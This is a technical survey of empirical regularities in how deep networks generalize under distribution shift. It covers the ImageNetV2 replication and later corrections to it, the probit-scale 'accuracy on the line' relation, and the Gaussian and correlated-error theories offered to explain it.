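# Empirical regularities in out-of-distribution generalization of deep networks

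## Training data, natural shift and the i.i.d. guarantee

A deep network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. In image classification, the setting for much of this research, an example is a photograph $x$ with a label $y$, such as "cow". Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a trained network to predict well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Most deployed systems need this ability because their data change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a wildlife camera is moved to another valley, or new buildings appear in next year's satellite pictures. Classical theory allows accuracy on such data to vary widely, but measurements on large collections of networks, many of them taken since 2019, show much more regular patterns.

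### Risk, plain training and the cow on the beach

Suppose that examples come from a probability distribution $D$ over pairs $(x, y)$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each prediction, and the risk of a network $f$ is its expected loss:

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus risk. Nobody knows $D$ exactly, so nobody can compute the risk. Plain training instead minimizes the average loss over the pooled training examples, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). In practice the training loss is smooth, because a count of errors gives the optimizer no slope to follow.

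ERM favours any pattern that lowers the average loss, whether or not the pattern holds in new data. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. If pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the rule "green means cow" finds those same shares of the cows, which looks respectable, but it misses every cow on a beach.

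Each country in this example is a domain, or environment, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. The green background is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes across domains. The difference between 80% and 90% suggests that the background is unreliable, and pooling the two sets hides that difference. Standard practice often goes further. For example, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other.

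Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, showed that a commercial image tagger recognized a cow on an Alpine pasture with 0.99 confidence, but for cows by the sea it returned labels such as "beach" and "water" and not "cow". They then measured the effect of unfamiliar locations with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine other locations in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate at the other locations was still more than double, so the surrounding scenery is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

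In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution for the same task. The network trained on full pictures had an ID accuracy of 81% and an OOD accuracy of 59%.

### What a held-out test set certifies

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the division of data into a training part and a test part as the one simple trick on which machine learning turns. The trick works because of the i.i.d. assumption: training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Under that assumption each test example is like the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is the network's true accuracy $a$. The share of correct answers on $n$ test examples, $\hat{a}$, estimates that chance, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how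 far the estimate can stray:

$$P(|\hat{a} - a| \geq t) \leq 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $t$ gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2n}$. For 10,000 test examples this is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that labels 7,500 of 10,000 test images correctly has a true accuracy between 73.6% and 76.4%, with 95% confidence. With 100 test images the margin would be ten times as wide. Hoeffding's inequality gives a slightly wider margin than necessary, and exact binomial intervals for 10,000 images extend at most about one point either way.

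The calculation does not depend on the network's size, architecture or training method. This generality explains much of the trust people place in test scores, but it comes with two conditions.

One condition of the guarantee is that the network must be fixed before anyone looks at its test score. If a laboratory compares 1,000 networks, all fixed in advance, the chances of a score falling outside its margin add up, and the margin that covers all the networks at once grows to 2.3 points, which is still tolerable. If researchers keep adjusting their networks in response to earlier scores on the same test set, this wider margin no longer applies. The resulting inflation of scores is usually called adaptive overfitting.

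The other condition, that future examples come from the same distribution as the test set, matters more here. The guarantee does not cover examples from another distribution $D'$. A million test examples from $D$ would narrow the margin around ID accuracy to 0.14 points but would not reduce the uncertainty about OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, therefore call the standard guarantee narrow. Bounds for changed distributions exist, but they require a limit on the distance between $D$ and $D'$.

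### A replication that should have changed nothing

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested how much this second condition matters when people try hard to satisfy it. ImageNet is a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and it was the central benchmark of computer vision for most of the 2010s. The team built a new test set for it by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, with upload dates from a similar period, and gave crowd workers a task closely modelled on the original, which was to pick out every image of a given class from a grid of 48 candidates. They then chose ten images per class to form the 10,000-image test set known as ImageNetV2. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten classes, producing a new test set of 2,000 images.

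Every network lost accuracy. On ImageNet the average loss was 11.8 points.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best on the original set) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet (best on the original set) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
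| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error rate into three parts. Write $L$ for the error rate, $S$ for the old test set and $D$ for its distribution, and $S'$ and $D'$ for the new ones:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

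The last bracket is sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 images, it accounts for about a point, far less than the observed drop of eleven. The bracket $L_S - L_D$ is the adaptivity gap, the inflation that comes from years of tuning on the old test set. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and the newer ones lost slightly less. They should have lost the most if adaptivity were the main cause, since their designers had the longest history of scores to tune against. The team conceded that this test would not detect a penalty of equal size for every network. Still, the middle bracket, the distribution gap, seemed the most likely main cause, meaning that the new images were somehow harder.

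A further experiment showed that small changes in how images are selected can substantially change accuracy. The selection frequency of an image is the share of crowd workers who pick it when asked for its class. ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original on this measure, and its reported average was 0.73, against 0.71 for the original. Two other test sets drew on the same pool of candidate images. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the average accuracy loss fell to 3.2 points. The other used the ten most frequently selected images in each class, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Average accuracy varied by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website.

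### How much of the drop was an artefact?

That sensitivity was a problem for the replication itself. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the replication team had matched selection frequencies incorrectly and could hardly have noticed the error from its own numbers.

About ten workers rated each image, so every measured frequency was noisy. The noise was unbiased, but the Flickr candidates were on the whole harder to recognize than the ImageNet images, which had already passed a quality filter. A high measured frequency is therefore more likely to overstate the true frequency for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image with the same measurement. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of coins that always land heads with a pile of fair coins. If one tosses each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins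 that land heads every time, those coins match the rigged ones on the recorded tosses but are still fair.

A simple model shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(3, 2) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(2, 2) distribution on Flickr, and that $n$ workers rate each image. The "matched" set then has the frequencies of a mixture of ImageNet and unfiltered Flickr images, with weight $4/(n+4)$ on the Flickr images. This weight is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty, so the bias shrinks as the number of workers grows but never quite disappears.

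Engstrom and colleagues then showed both sets of images to 40 new workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the two sets had earlier appeared to match. Reweighting the new images by these measurements reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for the remaining noise reduced it further, to 4.6 points with a standard statistical method and to 3.6 ± 1.5 with an explicit model of the noise. The last figure depends on modelling choices and may be too high, because the model doesn't account for some workers accepting more images than others. The correction also removed the small advantage of newer networks, which now gained about one point on the new set for each point on the old. There was still no sign of the diminishing returns that heavy adaptive overfitting would produce.

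In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later reexamined the labels. Many photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. Using revised annotations, they found more than one valid label in about 48% of ImageNetV2 images and 16% of the original images. Across 315 networks, the gap between the two sets ranged from roughly 6 to 14 points under ordinary scoring, from 0 to 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and from 0 to 6 when networks were scored on predicting all of them. Their conclusion that networks on average do as well or better on the new images is stronger than their figures support, because most networks kept some gap. The 48% and 16% also come from separate annotation efforts, and an earlier hand-labelled sample that they cite put the proportions much closer together,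 at 34.4% and 30.0%.

So the drop is not good evidence that networks do much worse on new images of equal difficulty. But the source of the difficulty matters little for the i.i.d. guarantee. A careful team copied a documented procedure, checked the one statistic it knew to be important, and still got a distribution on which standard accuracy was almost 12 points lower. People who deploy a classifier usually have far less control over the data it will receive.

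### Kinds of shift

ImageNetV2 is an example of natural shift, which comes from collecting unmodified data elsewhere, later or differently. Synthetic shift comes from altering existing examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses this division. Its natural shifts include household objects photographed in unusual scenes and neighbouring frames of a video, and its synthetic ones include added noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples, which are tiny changes computed to cause errors. Synthetic shifts are easy to define and reproduce. Natural ones are closer to what happens in deployment, but nobody can write down exactly what has changed. The paper cites an experiment in which people scored about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original, which suggests that the new task is still feasible.

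A separate distinction concerns which domains appear in training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, treat the data as a mixture of domains, where domain $d$ has distribution $P_d$:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in training. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from some hospitals has to work at another, and is usually judged by its average accuracy there. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training and only the proportions change, so the usual measure is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Many applications combine the two shifts. One WILDS task is to identify land use in satellite images taken in later years than the training images, and a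 standard network reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

These figures reflect a selection effect, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy dropped. They set aside several other real shifts, such as changes of location in driving footage, that caused no appreciable loss. A change of distribution removes the i.i.d. guarantee, but accuracy does not always fall as a result.

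Statisticians also classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Any joint distribution factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$, the rule linking inputs to labels, stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, so the correct label for the same input can change. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds label shift, in which the class frequencies, $p(y)$, change while the appearance of each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same.

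A change in the inputs alone can be fairly harmless. In a synthetic test in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), a ten-dimensional logistic rule generated the labels and the learner was also a logistic model. Because the learner could fit the true rule, shifting the inputs had only a minor effect on its error. This may not hold for deep networks trained on photographs, which may have fitted something other than the true rule. Real shifts are also seldom of just one kind, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that assuming covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks.

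The cow on the beach shows why a shift can be hard to classify. If the input is the whole photograph, the correct label is still "cow" wherever the animal stands, so only the inputs have changed. But if the input is only the background colour, its relation to the label has changed as well. Whether a network faces the mild problem or the severe one therefore depends on which features it relies on, and a test set drawn from the training distribution does not reveal them.

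The i.i.d. guarantee therefore doesn't hold under any of these shifts, and more test data from the old distribution can't restore it. Yet the networks in the ImageNet replication ranked in almost the same order on the new images, and their old scores closely predicted their new ones. This is more regularity than we would expect without the guarantee, and it raises the question of whether some other regularity holds when the guarantee doesn't, and for which shifts.

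## Accuracy on the line: the relation and a Gaussian explanation

The regularity in the ImageNet replication is common to many shifts. Models that share little except their training data have OOD accuracies close to one fixed function of their ID accuracies. Miller and colleagues tested several thousand models and found that, after a suitable rescaling, OOD accuracy is a nearly linear function of ID accuracy. They called this relation accuracy on the line.

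### The relation and the probit scale

Write $\mathrm{acc}_D(f)$ for the ID accuracy of a model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)$ for its OOD accuracy. The relation is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)) \approx u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) + v$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, falls below $t$. Its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into its value on the probit scale. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope $u$ and the intercept $v$ depend on the two distributions and are the same for all the models.

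Raw accuracies can't follow a sloping line indefinitely, because they can't exceed 100%. A one-point gain also removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one error in forty. On the probit scale, the first step is about ten times as long as the second. The logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, works about as well.

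The three CIFAR-10 classifiers in the earlier table illustrate the effect. On the new test set of Recht and colleagues, their accuracies fell by 12.5, 8.3 and 2.9 points, but on the probit scale the drops are nearly equal, at 0.45, 0.47 and 0.45. A line with slope 1 and an intercept of about −0.46 fits all three, even though one of them is not a deep network.

Miller and colleagues also give a definition with an explicit tolerance. A pair of distributions and a family of models have the $\varepsilon$-approximate correlation property if there is an increasing function $g$ such that, for every model $f$ in the family,

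$$|g(\mathrm{acc}_D(f)) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq \varepsilon$$

They conjecture that, for models trained by ERM on the original data, the shift from CIFAR-10 to its replication has this property with a tolerance of one percentage point when $g$ is a straight line on the probit scale. They conjecture the same for ImageNetV2 and a set of satellite images.

OOD accuracy can be predictable from ID accuracy even when the gap between them is large. Classical theory bounds this gap by a distance between the distributions, $|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \leq d(D, D')$, where $d$ may be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ assign to any event. Such a bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when OOD accuracy nearly equals ID accuracy. On ImageNetV2, accuracy was almost 12 points lower but still predictable to within about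 one point.

The relation also differs from a preserved ranking. Any increasing curve preserves the order of the models. A hospital could use that order to choose the best of five tumour detectors, but not to estimate how many tumours it will miss. With a known line, the hospital could estimate that number from the detector's ID accuracy. A close fit doesn't guarantee every ranking, though, since two models half a point apart may change places while both stay near the line.

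### An example with slope 0.7

Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the intercept is zero. A model with 90% ID accuracy has a probit value of 1.28. Multiplying this by the slope gives 0.90, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. The same calculation for better models gives the following.

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap (points) | ID error | OOD error | OOD error ÷ ID error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
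| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 10% | 18.5% | 1.85 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 |

As models improve, the gap in points shrinks, but the ratio of OOD to ID error almost triples, and at an ID accuracy of 99.9% it would be about 15. Someone who looked only at the gap would miss this increase and conclude that the better models are more robust. An engineer who expects one error in a hundred based on the ID test would see more than five on the new data. To reach 99% accuracy on that data, a model on this line would need an ID accuracy of about 99.96%.

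All of these models lie on the same line, so neither the shrinking gap nor the growing ratio can be used to compare training methods.

### The measurements

For each pair of distributions, Miller and colleagues trained many models on data from $D$, varying the architecture, optimizer, random seed and amount of data. They measured each model's accuracy on a test set from $D$ and another from $D'$, then plotted one accuracy against the other on probit axes and fitted a line. In all, they trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations.

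The table gives the $R^2$ of each fit, which is the share of the variation in probit-transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | OOD test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a further replication | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes drawn from ImageNet images | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images with simulated fog | 790 | 0.990 |
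| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| iWildCam, camera traps (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

A linear fit with an $R^2$ near 1 can still make errors that matter in practice, particularly when the models span a wide range of accuracies. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted lines to 66 of the ImageNet classifiers from the replication, whose accuracies ran from 21% to 83%. On raw accuracies the line had an $R^2$ of 0.988 but missed one model by 4.4 points. On the probit scale the $R^2$ was 0.998 and the largest miss was 1.0 point. By this standard, the relation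 is loose at 0.881, the value for the camera traps, and barely linear at 0.536.

On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization and optimizer settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the images. In each case the models stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A network trained on a tenth of the data is less accurate on both test sets, and its OOD accuracy is about what one would expect of any model with the same ID accuracy. The team repeated the experiments on CINIC-10, simulated fog, rendered objects and satellite images, and got the same result. On several of the shifts, older methods such as nearest neighbours, random forests and kernel machines followed the same lines as deep networks.

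Tumour detectors tested on slides from a new hospital showed no precise trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and pretraining on other data sometimes put models on a different line.

These experiments date from 2021 and mostly concern image classifiers of that period. The closest recent counterpart for language models is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved stages of training. They measured loss, which for a language model reflects how improbable it finds the correct text. Write $L_x$ and $L_y$ for a model's losses on two datasets, and $E_x$ and $E_y$ for the lowest losses that training on the given data could reach. The points then fall near a curve

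$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture, hardly moved it, and neither did changes in model size, context length or optimizer settings. Two models with the same pretraining data and similar training losses should therefore do about equally well on the other tasks. The parallel with image classifiers is close but not exact, because a web-scale corpus leaves no clean division between ID and OOD data, and the team compared general text with question-answering tasks. A later study, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), likewise found that ID loss predicted OOD loss better than geometric measures of the models' internal representations did.

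### A Gaussian model of the line

Nothing in the i.i.d. guarantee implies such a line, so it needs an explanation. Miller and colleagues proposed a simple setting in which they could prove that one appears. There are two equally common classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

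The vector $\mu$ points from the midpoint between the clouds to the centre of the positive class, and $\sigma$ is the noise in every direction.

A linear classifier has a weight vector $\theta$ and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$. The probability that it is positive is

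$$\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to both sides leaves the fraction in brackets, which is the ratio of signal to noise along the classifier's direction. In this model, the probit scale therefore measures that ratio as well as straightening the plot.

Now let the distribution shift. The new centre and noise are

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

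The number $\alpha$ weakens or strengthens the old signal, and $\gamma$ scales the noise. The vector $\Delta$ has length 1 and a random direction, all directions being equally likely, and $\beta$ sets how far the centre moves that way. Substituting $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ into the accuracy formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta)) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

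The term with $\alpha/\gamma$ gives a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The remaining term is each classifier's deviation from that line, which varies because it contains the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$.

High dimension makes this cosine small. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, its direction is just one more axis, and the cosine behaves like any single coordinate of $\Delta$. In a plane, a random direction often lies close to a given line. In 100,000 dimensions the typical cosine is about 0.003. More exactly, the probability that it exceeds $z$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-dz^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $z$ gives Theorem 1 of Miller and colleagues. With probability at least $1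 - \delta$,

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}(\theta)) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D(\theta))\right| \leq \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The theorem applies to any linear classifier trained only on data from $D$, because such data contain no information about $\Delta$. For $N$ classifiers at once, $2/\delta$ becomes $2N/\delta$, which loosens the bound only slightly because the term is inside a logarithm.

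The team's simulation used $d = 100{,}000$, $\sigma \approx 0.032$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, so its slope is 0.7, as in the earlier example. With these values and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.14 on the probit scale, or less than four points of accuracy for a model whose accuracy the line predicts to be 81.5%. A bound that holds for 3,000 classifiers simultaneously is only 0.24. With $d = 100$ and the other values unchanged, the single-classifier bound would be 4.3, which excludes almost nothing.

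With the same numbers, the centre of each class moves by about 18 times the noise in any one direction, so $D$ and $D'$ barely overlap and their total variation distance is close to its maximum of 1. The classical bound therefore permits any OOD accuracy. The linear relation still holds because nearly all of the random movement is at right angles to the direction any given classifier uses.

In the simulation, logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests did too, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

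The model has a visible shortcoming, however. Its line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%, while the three CIFAR-10 classifiers call for a slope near 1 and a clearly negative intercept. An earlier model by Recht and colleagues can produce an intercept. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, and the difficulties in test set $k$ follow a normal distribution with mean $m_k$ and variance $s_k^2$. A classifier with skill $c$ labels an image correctly with probability $\Phi(c - \tau)$. Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of $\Phi\big((c - m_k)/\sqrt{s_k^2 + 1}\big)$, and eliminating $c$ between the old test set ($k=1$) and the new one ($k=2$) gives an exact line on the probit scale with

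$$u = \frac{\sqrt{s_1^2 + 1}}{\sqrt{s_2^2 + 1}}, \qquad v = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_2^2 + 1}}$$

If the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, as on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues warned against taking this model as the true explanation. It assumes that one number captures how hard an image is for every classifier, which is much of what needs explaining, and nobody has identified what that number would be in a real photograph. The Gaussian model at least describes concrete data, so one can change the data and work out when the linear relation should fail.

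### Testing the covariance prediction

One such change concerns the shape of the noise. Suppose that the noise has a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction and which of them vary together. The probit accuracy is then $\theta^\top\mu / \sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. If the shift multiplies $\Sigma$ by a constant, every classifier's value shrinks by the same factor and the line remains. Now add independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ to every input. The squared noise along $\theta$ grows by the factor

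$$\frac{\theta^\top(\Sigma + \tau^2 I)\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta} = 1 + \frac{\tau^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$$

This factor is the same for all classifiers only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, if the original noise was equal in all directions. In one simulation, most inputs had variance 1/2 and a few had variance 1/200, and the shift added 1/8 to each variance. This raised the larger variances by a quarter but multiplied the smaller ones by 26. Classifiers that had gained ID accuracy by relying on the low-variance inputs lost most of that gain, and the classifiers' ID and OOD accuracies no longer fell on a line.

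Photographs vary more in some directions of pixel space than in others, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. The Gaussian model therefore predicts that Gaussian noise drawn independently for each pixel should disrupt the linear relation on CIFAR-10, and that noise with the same covariance as the images should largely preserve it. Miller and colleagues tested the same trained models on both kinds of noise, at similar magnitudes. The $R^2$ was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise.

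This is good evidence because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. But matched noise also appears as smooth blotches rather than speckle, and deep networks may respond to that difference for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The networks are also not linear in the pixels.

Deep networks are linear in their last layer, which computes scores from the features produced by earlier layers. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, therefore checked whether those features meet the theorem's conditions. They compared the features' class means and covariances on clean CIFAR-10 images with those on images with independent Gaussian noise, where the linear relation fails. The average cosine similarity was 0.69 for the means and 0.75 for the covariances, where 1 would mean that they differ only in scale. The team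 then applied test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabelled OOD images. A simple form of it, which recomputes the network's normalization statistics, raised the similarities to 0.99 and 0.97, and the models' accuracies then fell close to a line.

The theorem also predicts the slope, as the change in the length of the means divided by the change in the spread. Kim and colleagues calculated a slope of 0.751 from the features, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.758. The agreement was looser when they varied the length of training, with 0.782 predicted and 0.838 observed. They don't claim a full explanation. The theorem compares linear classifiers on one shared set of features, whereas each network learns its own. For different networks to fall on one line, the shift has to rescale all their features in nearly the same proportion. It did so here, with a standard deviation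 of 0.075 across architectures, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

### An explanation from shared mistakes

Mania and Sra start from the models' predictions and do not assume Gaussian data. Classifiers tend to get the same images right. If a classifier with 60% accuracy and one with 80% made independent mistakes, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 12% of images ($0.6 \times 0.2$). The dominance probability is Mania and Sra's term for the share of images that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet classifiers, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of the pairs. Mania and Sra call a set of models ordered in the ideal case where this probability is zero for every pair, so that a stronger model gets right every image that a weaker one does.

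Take three ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The middle model's advantage over the weakest comes from a block of images, with probability $p = 0.1$, that only the weakest gets wrong. The strongest model's further advantage comes from another block, with probability $r = 0.1$, that only it gets right. Under the new distribution these blocks have probabilities $p'$ and $r'$. If both grow or shrink by the same factor, the two steps keep their proportions and the three points stay on a line. Leaving aside small changes in the order, the middle model's distance from the line through the other two is

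$$\frac{|r'p - rp'|}{p + r}$$

This distance stays small if the shift can't change the two blocks by very different factors, and Mania and Sra's second condition ensures exactly that. For any three models, consider an event $A$ that fixes which of them are right and which are wrong, leaving out the cases where all three agree in being right or all three in being wrong. The distributions are close if

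$$(1 - \delta_1)\,P_D(A) - \nu_1 \;\leq\; P_{D'}(A) \;\leq\; (1 + \delta_2)\,P_D(A) + \nu_2$$

for small constants. The omitted cases are important. A shift can greatly increase the share of images that defeat every model, which lowers all the accuracies equally and leaves the points in line. The condition therefore allows a large drop and a precise trend together, as the measurements require.

Mania and Sra give two counterexamples to show that neither condition is enough alone. If the models are ordered but the shift is unrestricted, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can become 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points off the line. If the shift is as small as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but the models err independently, the same accuracies can become 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%.

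Between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the probability of such an event fell by at most 31% or rose by at most 38%, apart from an additive allowance of less than one percentage point. For nearly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, these limits guarantee a line within 4.2 points of all three. This guarantee is several times looser than the fit on the probit scale. Mania and Sra also left out one old classifier that lay near the line but would have made the distributions look much further apart. On CIFAR-10 they needed $\delta_2 = 1.7$, which gives a poor guarantee, even though the line for that shift is one of the most precise on record. So their conditions can explain an approximate line but not the precision of the observed one.

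They also question how special the probit scale is. A two-piece linear fit to the raw ImageNet accuracies had an $R^2$ of 0.997, compared with 0.998 for a single line on the probit scale. Both methods would fit a gently bending curve well, so data from one shift can't settle which description is more general.

Mania and Sra left open why classifiers make similar mistakes. Recent work shows that language models do so too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often language models give the same answers than would be expected by chance given their accuracies, and found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture. But correlated mistakes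 are a weaker condition than a full ordering, and neither study tested whether they produce a line under shift.

### Later theory

Two other groups proved relations of this kind for simple models without assuming that the classifier's direction is unrelated to a random movement of the class centres. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, studied networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and fixed, so that only the output layer is trained. They changed the covariance of Gaussian inputs while keeping the rule for the labels fixed, and calculated the squared error as the data and the network grew large together. Without regularization, ID and OOD error are exactly linearly related across networks of different widths that have more parameters than training examples, but the relation clearly fails for networks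 with fewer.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, treated classification as well, for linear models with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the high-dimensional limit, two such models with the same ID error rate also have the same OOD error rate, whatever their training loss, penalty strength, number of examples or label noise. Write $R_D$ and $R_{D'}$ for the error rates. If the label depends on no new directions under $D'$, the relation is

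$$\ln\tan(\pi R_{D'}) = \ln\tan(\pi R_D) + c$$

where $c$ depends only on the shift. The transformation closely resembles a probit scale applied to twice the error rate, and the slope is 1 with a constant offset. This has the same form as the CIFAR-10 pattern that the Gaussian model couldn't produce.

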